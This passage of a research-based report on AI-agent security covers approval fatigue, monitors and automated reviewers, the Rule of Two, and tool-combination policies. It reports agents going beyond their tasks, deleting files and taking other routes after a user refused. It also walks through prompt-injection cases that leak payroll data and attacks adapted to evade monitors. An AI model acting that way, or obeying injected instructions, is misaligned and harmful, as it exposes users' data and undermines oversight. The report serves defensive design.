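The statement on the last screen could come from a monitor like the one Hossain and colleagues built. It records the agent's actual tool calls, tracks which files the agent made from which others, and compares the result of each proposed action with the user's restrictions. It ignores the agent's account of its work, which an attacker could have influenced.

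In a test without human reviewers, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, including 95.0% of local violations and 86.2% of cumulative ones. It raised false alarms on 5 of 120 benign requests. When the researchers then let it block actions by itself, the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent running the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one running Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 benign runs.

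Without its accumulated record of earlier steps, the monitor detected only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations, compared with 69 for the full version. A gate can therefore decide on one action at a time and still catch most cumulative violations, as long as it keeps a record of earlier steps.

The test assumed that the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions. When the researchers hid part of that record, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. The agent also completed only 76.7% of its benign runs, because the monitor blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate. The record may well have similar gaps when an assistant works across several companies' services. The scripted attacks are also easier to catch than those of an opponent who studies the monitor. A fixed set of attacks adapted to evade the monitor reduced detection of cumulative violations to 75.0%.

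### Approval fatigue

People also approve requests that are visibly dangerous. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining prompts after seeing too many of them. The largest measurement of it is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, and Anthropic also ran an experiment.

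A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a single prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it missed. In the remaining 110 cases, both let the command through. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

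Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was making the automated reviewer the default. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so 13.6% may be too low for real use. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

People seem to refuse a much smaller share of bad requests when such requests are rare. Yan's participants refused 59.6% of bad requests when 7 of 18 requests were bad. Hossain and colleagues' participants refused 45.0% on the shortest screen, when half were bad. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% when there was one bad request in a session. The people, tasks and prompts also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A firm's assistant will be much closer to Anthropic's test, where bad requests were rare.

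People describe their own behavior more favorably. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approval as a sign of what a user wants, because it may only reflect tiredness or a deadline. Choosing "always allow" on the fiftieth prompt is weak evidence that a user considered the access and accepted it.

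### What Claude Code's automated reviewer can see

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated reviewer, called auto mode, the default on several paid plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a later version that starts in auto mode on every plan, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three plans. Wang and colleagues' observation that no product relied on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe was correct in April, but these defaults have made it out of date.

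The automated reviewer decides on one action at a time but reads some of the history. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its input consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool outputs so that instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the reviewer. It also removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic has since added some context about the agent's surroundings, such as whether the destination for code is public or private.

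With this design, the reviewer loses some information about where data came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up. In the invoice case, the reviewer would see the instruction to send totals only and the command that created `report.csv`. If that command visibly copied the raw rows, the reviewer could notice that sending the file would break the instruction. But if the agent attached a file that already existed, the reviewer would have only the file's name to judge by. The reviewer therefore has more information than the manager reading a single prompt and less than Hossain and colleagues' monitor. The experiment with the 1,053 testers doesn't measure this difference, because its dangerous commands were clearly dangerous from their text alone.

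An earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

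Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That makes sense for someone who will review a few changes carefully, but reviewers in Anthropic's experiment quickly became less careful.

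### Prompts that don't show the effect

Even a careful reviewer, whether a person or a model, can't judge an effect that the approval prompt leaves out. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports in which coding agents misused files or were open to such misuse. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough; some reports involved both. One agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation, but approving it allowed any code inside that file to run. Because people choose what to report publicly, these figures can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a lack of either information or attention can lead to damage.

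In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the first problem separately. In their example, an agent is asked to remove old build files and compile the project again. It proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command whose effect depends on a file in the project. In one project the command deletes only the old build files, but in another it deletes the source code and its history. Anyone who sees only the command has to approve it in both projects or reject it in both.

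Researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command hid something destructive, and paired each with a task that had the same request and command but harmless code. Claude Code's auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. The researchers then replaced its reviewer with their own system, Caper, which first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A reviewing model gets a short report of the files the command changed, the sensitive files it read and the connections it attempted, and then allows the command or undoes it. With Caper, harm occurred in 6.9% of the dangerous tasks. Both versions used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the 62.7% figure doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own models.

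Stricter review did not make up for being unable to see the effects. In the researchers' own test software, the reviewing model reduced harm to 17.6% without the report of effects, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the report, harm was 7.8% and the model blocked 1.0% of the twins.

This only partly helps an office assistant, which can't send an email, look at the consequences and take the email back. It can, however, show the manager the contents of an attachment instead of the file's name. Caper could also miss violations that build up over several commands. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could split a harmful change across commands that each look harmless, and neither of their tests included such an attacker.

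### Permitted actions that exceed the task

An agent can also do more than anyone asked without exceeding its permissions. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Folder-level permission cannot specify which task the folder is to be used for.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem with 500 harmless requests in about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, some project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's live passwords. The agent's permissions allow it to delete that file, and several agents did.

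In three products that let the agent continue without asking, the agent went beyond its task in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. In OpenHands, which asks before continuing, it did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed about as many tasks as the others, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out. The products differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap, but this comparison is the best evidence for asking.

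Stating the limits of the task in the request helped too. On 76 pairs of scenarios, Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6 never exceeded the task when the request spelled out what the user agreed to, but exceeded it in 17.1% of runs when that text was missing. The difference shrank to 2.6 points in the larger set, where the scenarios also varied in other respects. A sentence such as "use only the March total" takes the manager almost no effort to write, so it's worth including even if the benefit is small.

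When a user refuses an action, the agent may still get the same result another way. Another of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Finding another way is often what the user wants, for example if the agent can finish the job without a sensitive file. But when the manager stops the assistant from emailing a salary to an unknown address, the manager means to prevent the leak, and the assistant could still leak the salary through a web address.

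### What better prompts can repair

Prompts can show effects, file contents, the user's original restriction and the steps that led to the request. This solves much of the problem of missing information, but the added details take time to read, and fatigue comes mostly from the time prompts take. The median decision on Hossain and colleagues' best screen took twice as long as on their shortest. Approving 100 web requests a day at that speed would take the manager about 55 minutes, nearly all of it spent on harmless pages. The manager would soon stop reading or choose "always allow".

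A firm can get more useful review from people by asking for it less often. Hossain and colleagues propose that software should decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. Asking about larger units of work may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than safety, but they do show that people read the plans before answering. Zhong and colleagues instead postpone approval, using a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has reviewed them together. This works for edits and deletions, but it can't undo the leak of a secret.

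If an assistant has persistent memory, its approval prompts need to show history from before the current session. If the assistant acts on a preference that an outsider planted through a web page weeks ago, a log of today's steps would trace the preference only to the assistant's own notes. The log would also have to show the web page.

The permission screen could improve in a similar way. When the manager adds web access to an assistant that already reads payroll, the software could work out what the combined grants allow and warn that a web page could now cause salaries to leak. But a manager who needs both grants would probably accept the warning and continue, and the warning would not stop a later leak.

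## Restricting whole combinations by rule

A warning leaves each decision to the manager. The firm can instead decide once which kinds of access no agent may hold together, and have software enforce that rule. To do this, the firm labels each access grant by kind, chooses which combination of labels to forbid, and decides what happens when an agent reaches that combination.

### Labels, limits and responses

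The office assistant's grants already have the labels "private data", "untrusted input" and "outbound channel". Suppose the firm forbids any agent from having all three at once. Whenever someone requests a grant, the software adds the grant's labels to those the agent already has.

If the assistant has only the payroll folder and the manager tries to connect web access, which has the other two labels, the combination would have all three. The firm can refuse the web access, grant it but remove payroll while it is connected, or allow both under supervision, for example by having the manager approve each web request. Refusal gives up the most useful work. Supervision keeps that work but, unlike refusal, depends heavily on someone paying attention.

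A rule about kinds of access also covers tools that nobody had in mind when writing it. If the manager connects a chat app next year, the firm only has to label it.

Like the inventory, the labels have to describe actions rather than products, because one product can supply all three capabilities needed for a leak. Willison's example is a GitHub connector built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models. The connector could read public bug reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them.

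Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that tools could declare their own labels, so that software can allow an action, block it or ask for approval. That would save the firm much of the labelling, but a careless or dishonest toolmaker could leave a label out. A cautious firm would give a tool with no declared labels all three until someone had checked it.

### Earlier rules about combinations

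Accountants and computer scientists restricted combinations long before AI agents existed. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson made separation of duty part of a formal security model. Separation of duty means that different people carry out the steps of a sensitive task. In purchasing, one employee might authorise the order, another record the delivery and a third authorise the payment. An employee would then need an accomplice to pay for goods that never arrived.

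Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) made such rules depend on what a person has already read. A consultant may start with any client's files, but after reading one bank's files, may not open those of a competing bank. An oil company's files remain available because it doesn't compete with the bank.

Kirin, described in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009), is the closest precedent for agents. When an Android app was installed, Kirin checked the permissions it requested against a short list of forbidden combinations. For example, an app that could detect phone calls, record audio and use the internet would fail, because those permissions, though ordinary individually, would together let it record a conversation and send it to someone.

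In a test on 311 of the most popular apps in Android's official store, Kirin's rules flagged ten. Five had dangerous functions, and the other five had permissions that were dangerous but reasonable for what the apps did. Half the alarms were therefore false, but only about 3 per cent of apps raised one, so a phone could refuse every flagged app with little inconvenience to its owner.

The same approach is much more restrictive for agents. Neelou and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents combined private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel, so banning the combination outright would exclude nearly every product. Rules for agents therefore need to allow the combination under some conditions.

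### From the lethal trifecta to the Rule of Two

Willison advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the lethal trifecta entirely. By June 2025 he had listed 17 products and features in which this kind of attack had worked, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by closing the outbound channel, but no vendor can do that for tools that a user has combined from several companies.

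He also distrusts products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways. If each new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The trifecta concerns stolen data. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete the firm's records, but can't send anything out, doesn't have it. Meta drew on Willison's idea and widened it in October 2025. Under its Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of these properties in one session:

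- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as deleting a file or placing an order. The rule takes its name from a similar one for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers avoid code that handles untrustworthy input, is written in a language prone to memory errors and runs with high privileges, all at once.

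Meta presents the limit as temporary, to last until research lets agents reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start a new session partway through, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". A new session helps only if persistent memory doesn't carry over text from the old one.

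### Meta's worked designs

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to stop this and also presents designs for three other agents.

| Design | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the third |
|---|---|---|
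| Email-Bot with trusted senders | B and C | It reads only messages from trustworthy people, such as close friends |
| Email-Bot in a test environment | A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems |
| Email-Bot with checked sending | A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks the draft first |
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
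| Web research assistant | A and C | Its browser runs in isolation without saved logins, and it gets little private information beyond the user's first request |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | Software filters what it reads by who wrote it, and people review material that the filter wrongly blocked |

Most of these designs narrow the third property without removing it. The travel assistant still spends the user's money, and Email-Bot still sends messages. An agent that follows the rule this way has two properties without restriction and a guarded version of the third, so its safety depends on how good the guard is. Only the test environment removes the third property completely, and Email-Bot would be of little use for managing the user's inbox if it had no access to it.

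A narrow rule can spare the travel assistant's user from approving every page. The assistant may browse, but it may not open an address that it has composed itself, so it can't put a passport number into one. This rule is close to the index check that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

The research assistant has a gap, which Meta partly acknowledges by exempting the user's first request from its limit on private information. If the manager asks such an agent to find the tax due on the director's £72,000 salary, the request contains private data, so the agent has all three properties even without access to payroll. Meta would have the product tell users how it might share their data, which leaves the manager to remember not to type the salary.

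### Switching properties during a session

Partway through a session, an agent can also change which two properties it has. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C so it can use the internet, then makes a one-way switch to B by disabling communication when it accesses internal systems.

The switch has to be one-way because whatever an agent reads stays in its context, even after it closes the browser or the payroll folder. Software can, however, immediately remove the agent's ability to send. Once an agent's context has held both untrusted input and private data, the agent should therefore have no free use of property C for the rest of the session. Brewer and Nash's consultant is similarly restricted after opening the first bank's files.

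For example, suppose the assistant looks up a tax rate on the web. The software then turns off its web access and its ability to send anything, and the assistant opens the payroll folder, works out the deductions and shows them to the manager. A hidden instruction on the tax page might spoil the calculation, but it couldn't get the salaries out. If the assistant opened payroll before the web page, the instruction could make it send out a salary immediately.

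Disabling communication covers only half of property C. After the switch, the assistant could still follow an instruction from the web to change a bank account number in the payroll file. The firm should therefore make the folder read-only when it disables communication.

### Harm with only two properties

The Rule of Two is easiest to criticize for letting an agent both process untrusted input and change things. An assistant that can open web pages and send email could send a firm's accountant a fraudulent payment request, even if it has never seen any of the firm's data.

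Whether the assistant breaks Meta's rule depends on whether the manager's email account counts as a "sensitive system". Meta states that hijacking an agent with only A and C has no meaningful impact. That is true in a test environment, where nothing the agent can change matters, but not for an assistant whose emails people obey because they think the manager wrote them. The firm should therefore count a system as sensitive if an unwanted change to it would be harmful, even if it contains no secrets.

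That reading makes the rule safer but much stricter. Few useful agents would qualify for A and C, since people mostly want agents to change things that matter. The rule would nearly forbid untrusted input for any agent that can do anything important without supervision.

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) deals with a similar pair in OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Microsoft advises users to assume that an agent able to browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process malicious input, and to prioritize containment and recovery rather than rely on prevention alone. A firm could apply this to the accountant by requiring a phone call before any urgent payment, whoever seems to have requested it.

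The designs with B and C have a different weakness, because they depend on knowing which sources to trust. An attacker may take over a friend's email account, or a friend may innocently forward a stranger's message containing a hidden instruction. Filtering by author has the same limit. A filter that trusted Cline as an author would have let through the malicious version that an attacker released under its name. These designs still reduce the danger a great deal, since an attacker must first compromise a particular person or company rather than just send an email.

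Supervision, the remaining option, brings back the problems of item-by-item approval, though the rule means fewer prompts because the manager has to approve only the actions that would complete the combination. On the best approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, people still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. At that rate, supervision would cut the illustrative loss of 20 payroll records a month to about 5, while removing the outbound channel would cut it to zero.

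Meta concedes much of this, noting that a compliant design can still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. It recommends several layers of defence. It also expects the rule to fit some valuable uses badly, such as background work where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, and is researching the use of agents to supervise other agents in these cases.

Meta also says that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it. Satisfying the rule doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges or spam, or against milder effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. PocketOS illustrates the risk of mistakes. A coding agent that reads only its company's own files and can change live systems has B and C, like Meta's internal coding agent, so it satisfies the rule but can still delete the database.

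These limits are a fair answer to anyone who expected the rule to cover every risk, but they are harder to reconcile with Meta's statement that following the framework "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. The reduction is deterministic when software removes a property. When a person approves each message, or the agent trusts certain senders, the reduction depends on how often the person or the sender fails.

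### Splitting grants among several agents

A firm might try to satisfy the rule by replacing the assistant with two agents and dividing its permissions between them. One agent opens web pages, which gives it A and C. The other reads payroll and sends email, which gives it B and C. Each agent has only two of the properties, so each passes.

The clerk agent needs the tax rates that the researcher agent finds, so the firm gives both agents a shared notes file. The researcher then copies a malicious instruction from a web page into the notes, and the clerk follows it and emails the salaries to a stranger. Together, the agents have the combination that the rule was meant to prevent, although checking each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong.

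Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, gives a method for finding such cases. It draws a link from one agent to another when the first can write to something that the second can read. If two agents can message each other directly, the link runs both ways, because even a reply can carry an instruction. An agent's effective autonomy is then everything it can do itself plus everything that the agents it can reach through these links can do:

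E(U) = the union of A(V) for every agent V reachable from U, including U itself,

where A(V) is the set of actions that agent V may take.

With the shared file, the researcher's effective autonomy includes web pages, payroll and sending. These cover A, B and C, so the firm should treat the pair as one agent under the rule. The clerk's effective autonomy includes only its own actions, because it can't write anything the researcher reads. If the clerk could also write to the shared file, salaries could reach the researcher and leak through a web address.

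Parisel doesn't count every link. A link counts only when the two agents' permissions lie far enough apart in the organisation, as measured by

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity multiplier from 1 to 2. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. With a multiplier of 1.75, the distance between their resources is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Resources in Operations and Corporate share only the whole company, so their distance is 1.75 × 1/2, or about 0.88. The example sets the threshold for links at about 0.22.

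That threshold would miss the link between the researcher and the clerk. If the notes and the payroll folder both belonged to Finance, at depth 2, their distance would be at most 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06, and the link would disappear. The measure reflects separation within a company, but the firm is worried about an outsider. Parisel also acknowledges that reading and deleting the same resource have a distance of zero, since the measure ignores how much damage an action does. A small firm can keep every link by setting the threshold to zero.

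The method also checks for what Parisel calls collusion, which doesn't require bad intent. In one form especially relevant to supervision, an agent requesting access writes evidence into a queue that a second agent reads before deciding whether to allow it. In Parisel's example, both agents stay within the limit on how far one agent's permissions may reach, but the first can influence the decision about its own request. A firm that met Meta's supervision requirement with a second agent could create the same arrangement. Anthropic removes the working agent's explanations from its automated reviewer's input to prevent similar influence.

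Parisel tests the theory on an invented company and reports no experiment, so it isn't known how many of the links it finds would matter in practice. It probably finds too many, because it ignores timing and any filters on what agents pass to each other. If software between the researcher and the clerk accepted only a percentage figure, a web page could still supply the wrong tax rate, but it couldn't pass on an instruction to email the salaries. Splitting the grants would then satisfy the purpose of the rule. It mostly hides the combination when the agents can exchange free text, especially if both run on the same model and the same wording would deceive both.

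### The office assistant under the rule

The assistant has five unsafe pairs of grants, and each includes either web pages or sending email. Gating those two grants therefore covers all five pairs. Only three combinations give the assistant as many grants as possible while remaining safe, and they match Meta's three permitted pairs of properties.

| Free to use | Properties | Removed or supervised |
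|---|---|---|
| Payroll, incoming email and memory | A and B | Web pages and sending email |
| Payroll and sending email | B and C | Incoming email, memory and web pages |
| Web pages and sending email | A and C | Payroll, incoming email and memory |

The first row suits the manager best. The assistant can still do all its reading, remembering and drafting without supervision. But every task that ends in a message has to wait for the manager, so the assistant can no longer answer the accountant while the manager is in a meeting or chase a supplier overnight. It also can't look up a tax rule on a live page.

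Saving a note to memory arguably changes state, so under a literal reading of the Rule of Two, the assistant in the first row would have all three properties. The firm can reasonably ignore this as long as every session that shares the memory has the same restrictions. A later session that reads a planted note would then have no unrestricted way to send data out either.

The firm can make the restrictions less burdensome by replacing live web access with stored copies of pages. The assistant can then browse freely, because no request reaches an outsider's server. Sending email becomes the only outbound channel and the only grant that needs supervision. If the assistant prepares ten emails a day and the manager spends 33 seconds on each, the median time on Hossain and colleagues' best screen, approval takes about five and a half minutes a day.

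The firm could also let the assistant write to a few trusted recipients without approval, as Meta permits for Email-Bot. The accountant is an obvious choice, being already allowed to see the payroll. This protects the salaries from strangers unless someone takes over the accountant's account, but an attacker could again use the assistant to send a fraudulent payment request. The firm might therefore let the assistant send the accountant only a monthly total in a fixed format, and have the manager approve everything else.

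An email can mislead the assistant even when both grants are gated. The assistant might wrongly report that an employee has changed banks, and the manager might then update the payroll file by hand. Paying a month's salary to a thief is a serious loss for a small firm, although Meta puts misinformation among the lower-consequence outcomes of prompt injection.

### What official guidance says about combinations

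Official sources mostly offer general advice rather than a rule of this kind. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public about the security of agents. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats, that these concerns hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The report summarizes comments and doesn't set rules about which combinations to forbid.

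Some respondents described the problem. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, warned that an agent can gradually accumulate data, credentials and influence through actions that are each permitted, "with no single step triggering a rule". But limits on combinations weren't among the most common requests. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), those included least privilege, narrowly scoped credentials, human oversight that varies with risk, and a software layer that enforces policy deterministically. Such a layer could enforce a rule about combinations, but someone would have to write the rule first.

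OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, comes closer. OWASP (2025) worked with more than 100 experts on its current list for agents, which it released in December 2025 and which is separate from its list for language-model applications. Tool misuse is second on the list for agents. According to *Living off the Agent*, by the security vendor Aviatrix, this includes cases where a chain of tools produces an outcome that no single tool was authorised to produce.

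The recommended controls mostly apply to one tool at a time. Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice to give each tool its own least-privilege profile, with "no send/delete rights for email summarizers" as an example. This example is in effect a rule about a combination. Sending email is a normal permission, and OWASP withholds it because the agent reads email. OWASP also advises monitoring for unusual sequences of tools, such as a database read followed by an external transfer. Monitoring allows the combination, so it may catch a leak only after it has started.

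Velida, a developer, applied the advice to a personal agent that answers questions about health records. All 12 of its tools only read data, and the software lets them contact only one fixed address. Hidden instructions could make the agent read too much, but it has no tool for sending the records to a stranger or deleting them. This works because the agent's job doesn't include writing to anyone.

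OWASP (2026) updated its list for language-model applications in August, and the new version moves further towards limiting access. Excessive agency, where an agent can do more than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Citadelo. OWASP now advises designers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit what the model can then do. It also recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as shell commands and unrestricted web requests, which would rule out the office assistant's web grant in its current form.

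The same list contains evidence against building a whole policy around prompt injection. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on data from 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and the rest on experts' votes. Incident counts alone would have dropped prompt injection from the top ten, but the experts' votes kept it first. OWASP attributes the low count to the effort companies put into defence, which is plausible but hard to check. The incidents also came from public vulnerability databases, which record software faults and so may miss cases where an assistant leaks data through valid permissions.

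### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode lets users switch off a whole kind of access. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organisations such as companies and universities, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI intends it for a small number of people who face advanced threats, such as executives, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

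Lockdown Mode mainly removes outbound channels. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker. ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and agent mode and the long-form research feature are unavailable. Memory and file uploads still work. A prompt injection can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and distort its answer. In Meta's terms, the mode keeps A (processing untrusted input) and B (access to sensitive systems or private data) and restricts C (changing state or communicating externally).

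It is less selective than the Rule of Two because it doesn't check whether the other properties are present, so even someone who only wants to plan a holiday loses live browsing. But OpenAI doesn't have to classify the user's data correctly, and the restriction doesn't rely on prompts that a tired user might approve.

The mode wouldn't automatically make the office assistant safe. On personal and small business accounts, it blocks actions in connected apps that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, the administrator controls which app actions are allowed. If the firm's administrator left email sending on, the assistant could still read a malicious message and forward other emails to a stranger. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable actions that change anything in an app unless they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. They couldn't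 confirm this for an action that can send email to any address.

Users of personal and small business accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which they are most likely to do when a task needs the web. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a firm that uses both products has to restrict Codex separately. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode prevents data leaks, and it lists "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" among the remaining risks.

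## Measuring what category-wide restrictions block and miss

Banning a combination reduces leaks but also prevents the office assistant from doing some useful work for its manager. To judge whether the ban is worthwhile, the firm needs to know what share of harmful attempts it stops, what share of legitimate tasks it stops, and how much of that stopped work people then finish another way with fewer controls. A count of blocked combinations doesn't measure any of these, since the firm could block every combination without knowing how many were dangerous.

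### How Microsoft's compositor works

The most detailed count comes from Microsoft. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, July 2026) describes a "compositor", software that decides before a session starts whether an agent may use a given set of tools in it.

Each tool has a written policy. It gives the sensitivity of the data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether that data may leave the organisation, and which way the tool moves data. It also lists the network zones where the tool may run, the longest session it may join, and a set of standard security controls, each at "allow", "restrict" or "deny". When an agent requests several tools, the compositor works through four steps:

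1. It looks for contradictions, such as one policy that forbids sending data outside and another that permits use on the public internet.
2. For each security control, it takes the strictest setting in any of the policies. One "deny" outweighs any number of "allow" settings.
3. It combines the rest in the same way. The session takes the highest sensitivity of any tool, a ban on sending data outside applies to every tool, and only the network zones that all the tools permit remain. It rejects the set if no zone remains, or if confidential data would share a session with an outbound tool.
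4. It compares the combined controls with the combined data flow. It rejects the set if a control denies crossing the organisation's boundary and the session has both an outbound tool and any data above public.

Adding a tool can therefore tighten the result or leave it unchanged, but never loosen it.

In the default strict mode, every tool must also be cleared for the most sensitive data in the session. For example, a planning tool cleared only for internal data can't be used in a session with confidential files. The looser mode drops this requirement. The system also labels data while a session runs, but the block rates come entirely from the check done before the session starts.

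### Where the block rates come from

Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 policies for 32 tools. Ten were common business tools, such as a database query and a Slack notifier, and 22 resembled the tools of a coding agent. They then ran the check on every pair and every set of three.

| What they combined | Combinations | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
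| Three policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Two tools, in either order | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Three tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates follow from how the catalogue distributes its policies across sensitivity levels, as Schneider and colleagues acknowledge. Strict mode permits a pair only if both policies are at the same level. The policy for sending email is internal but outbound, and it cannot be paired with any other policy in either mode. Of the other fifteen policies, six are confidential, four are internal, three are public and two are restricted, which gives 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 permitted pairs and leaves 95 that fail.

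Relabelling the four internal policies as confidential would put ten policies at the same level and allow 49 pairs to pass. The block rate would fall from 79.2% to 59.2% without any change to the tools.

The higher failure rate for sets of three tools adds little information beyond the rate for pairs. In this catalogue, a set of three fails exactly when it contains a failing pair, and sets of three fail more often because they contain more pairs. Three tools could also fail even if every pair passes, when each pair shares a network zone but no zone suits all three. This doesn't happen in the catalogue.

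Nobody labelled the blocked combinations as harmful or harmless, and Schneider and colleagues write that their algorithm can't distinguish a block that prevented a real violation from one that stopped legitimate work because a policy was too coarse. A few cases are easy to judge from the catalogue. Blocking a document reader from sharing a session with a cloud upload tool is sensible. But both modes also block web search, which counts as public and outbound, from being combined with the tool an agent uses to ask its user a question, which counts as internal. An agent searching the web therefore couldn't ask which of two suppliers the user meant.

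Both modes also permit some harmful combinations. The labels record how sensitive data is but not who wrote it, so a web tool and a Slack tool may share a session. A hostile page could then lead the agent to post a false message in the firm's name.

The compositor would block the office assistant from combining access to the payroll folder with either access to web pages or the ability to send email. This would close the direct routes for a salary leak, but it would also prevent the assistant from answering the accountant.

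*POLAR* (2026), which tests a gate for customer-service agents, also lists 1,745 blocked decisions without labelling them harmful or benign. The paper warns that the counts alone don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

### Tests that label the harm

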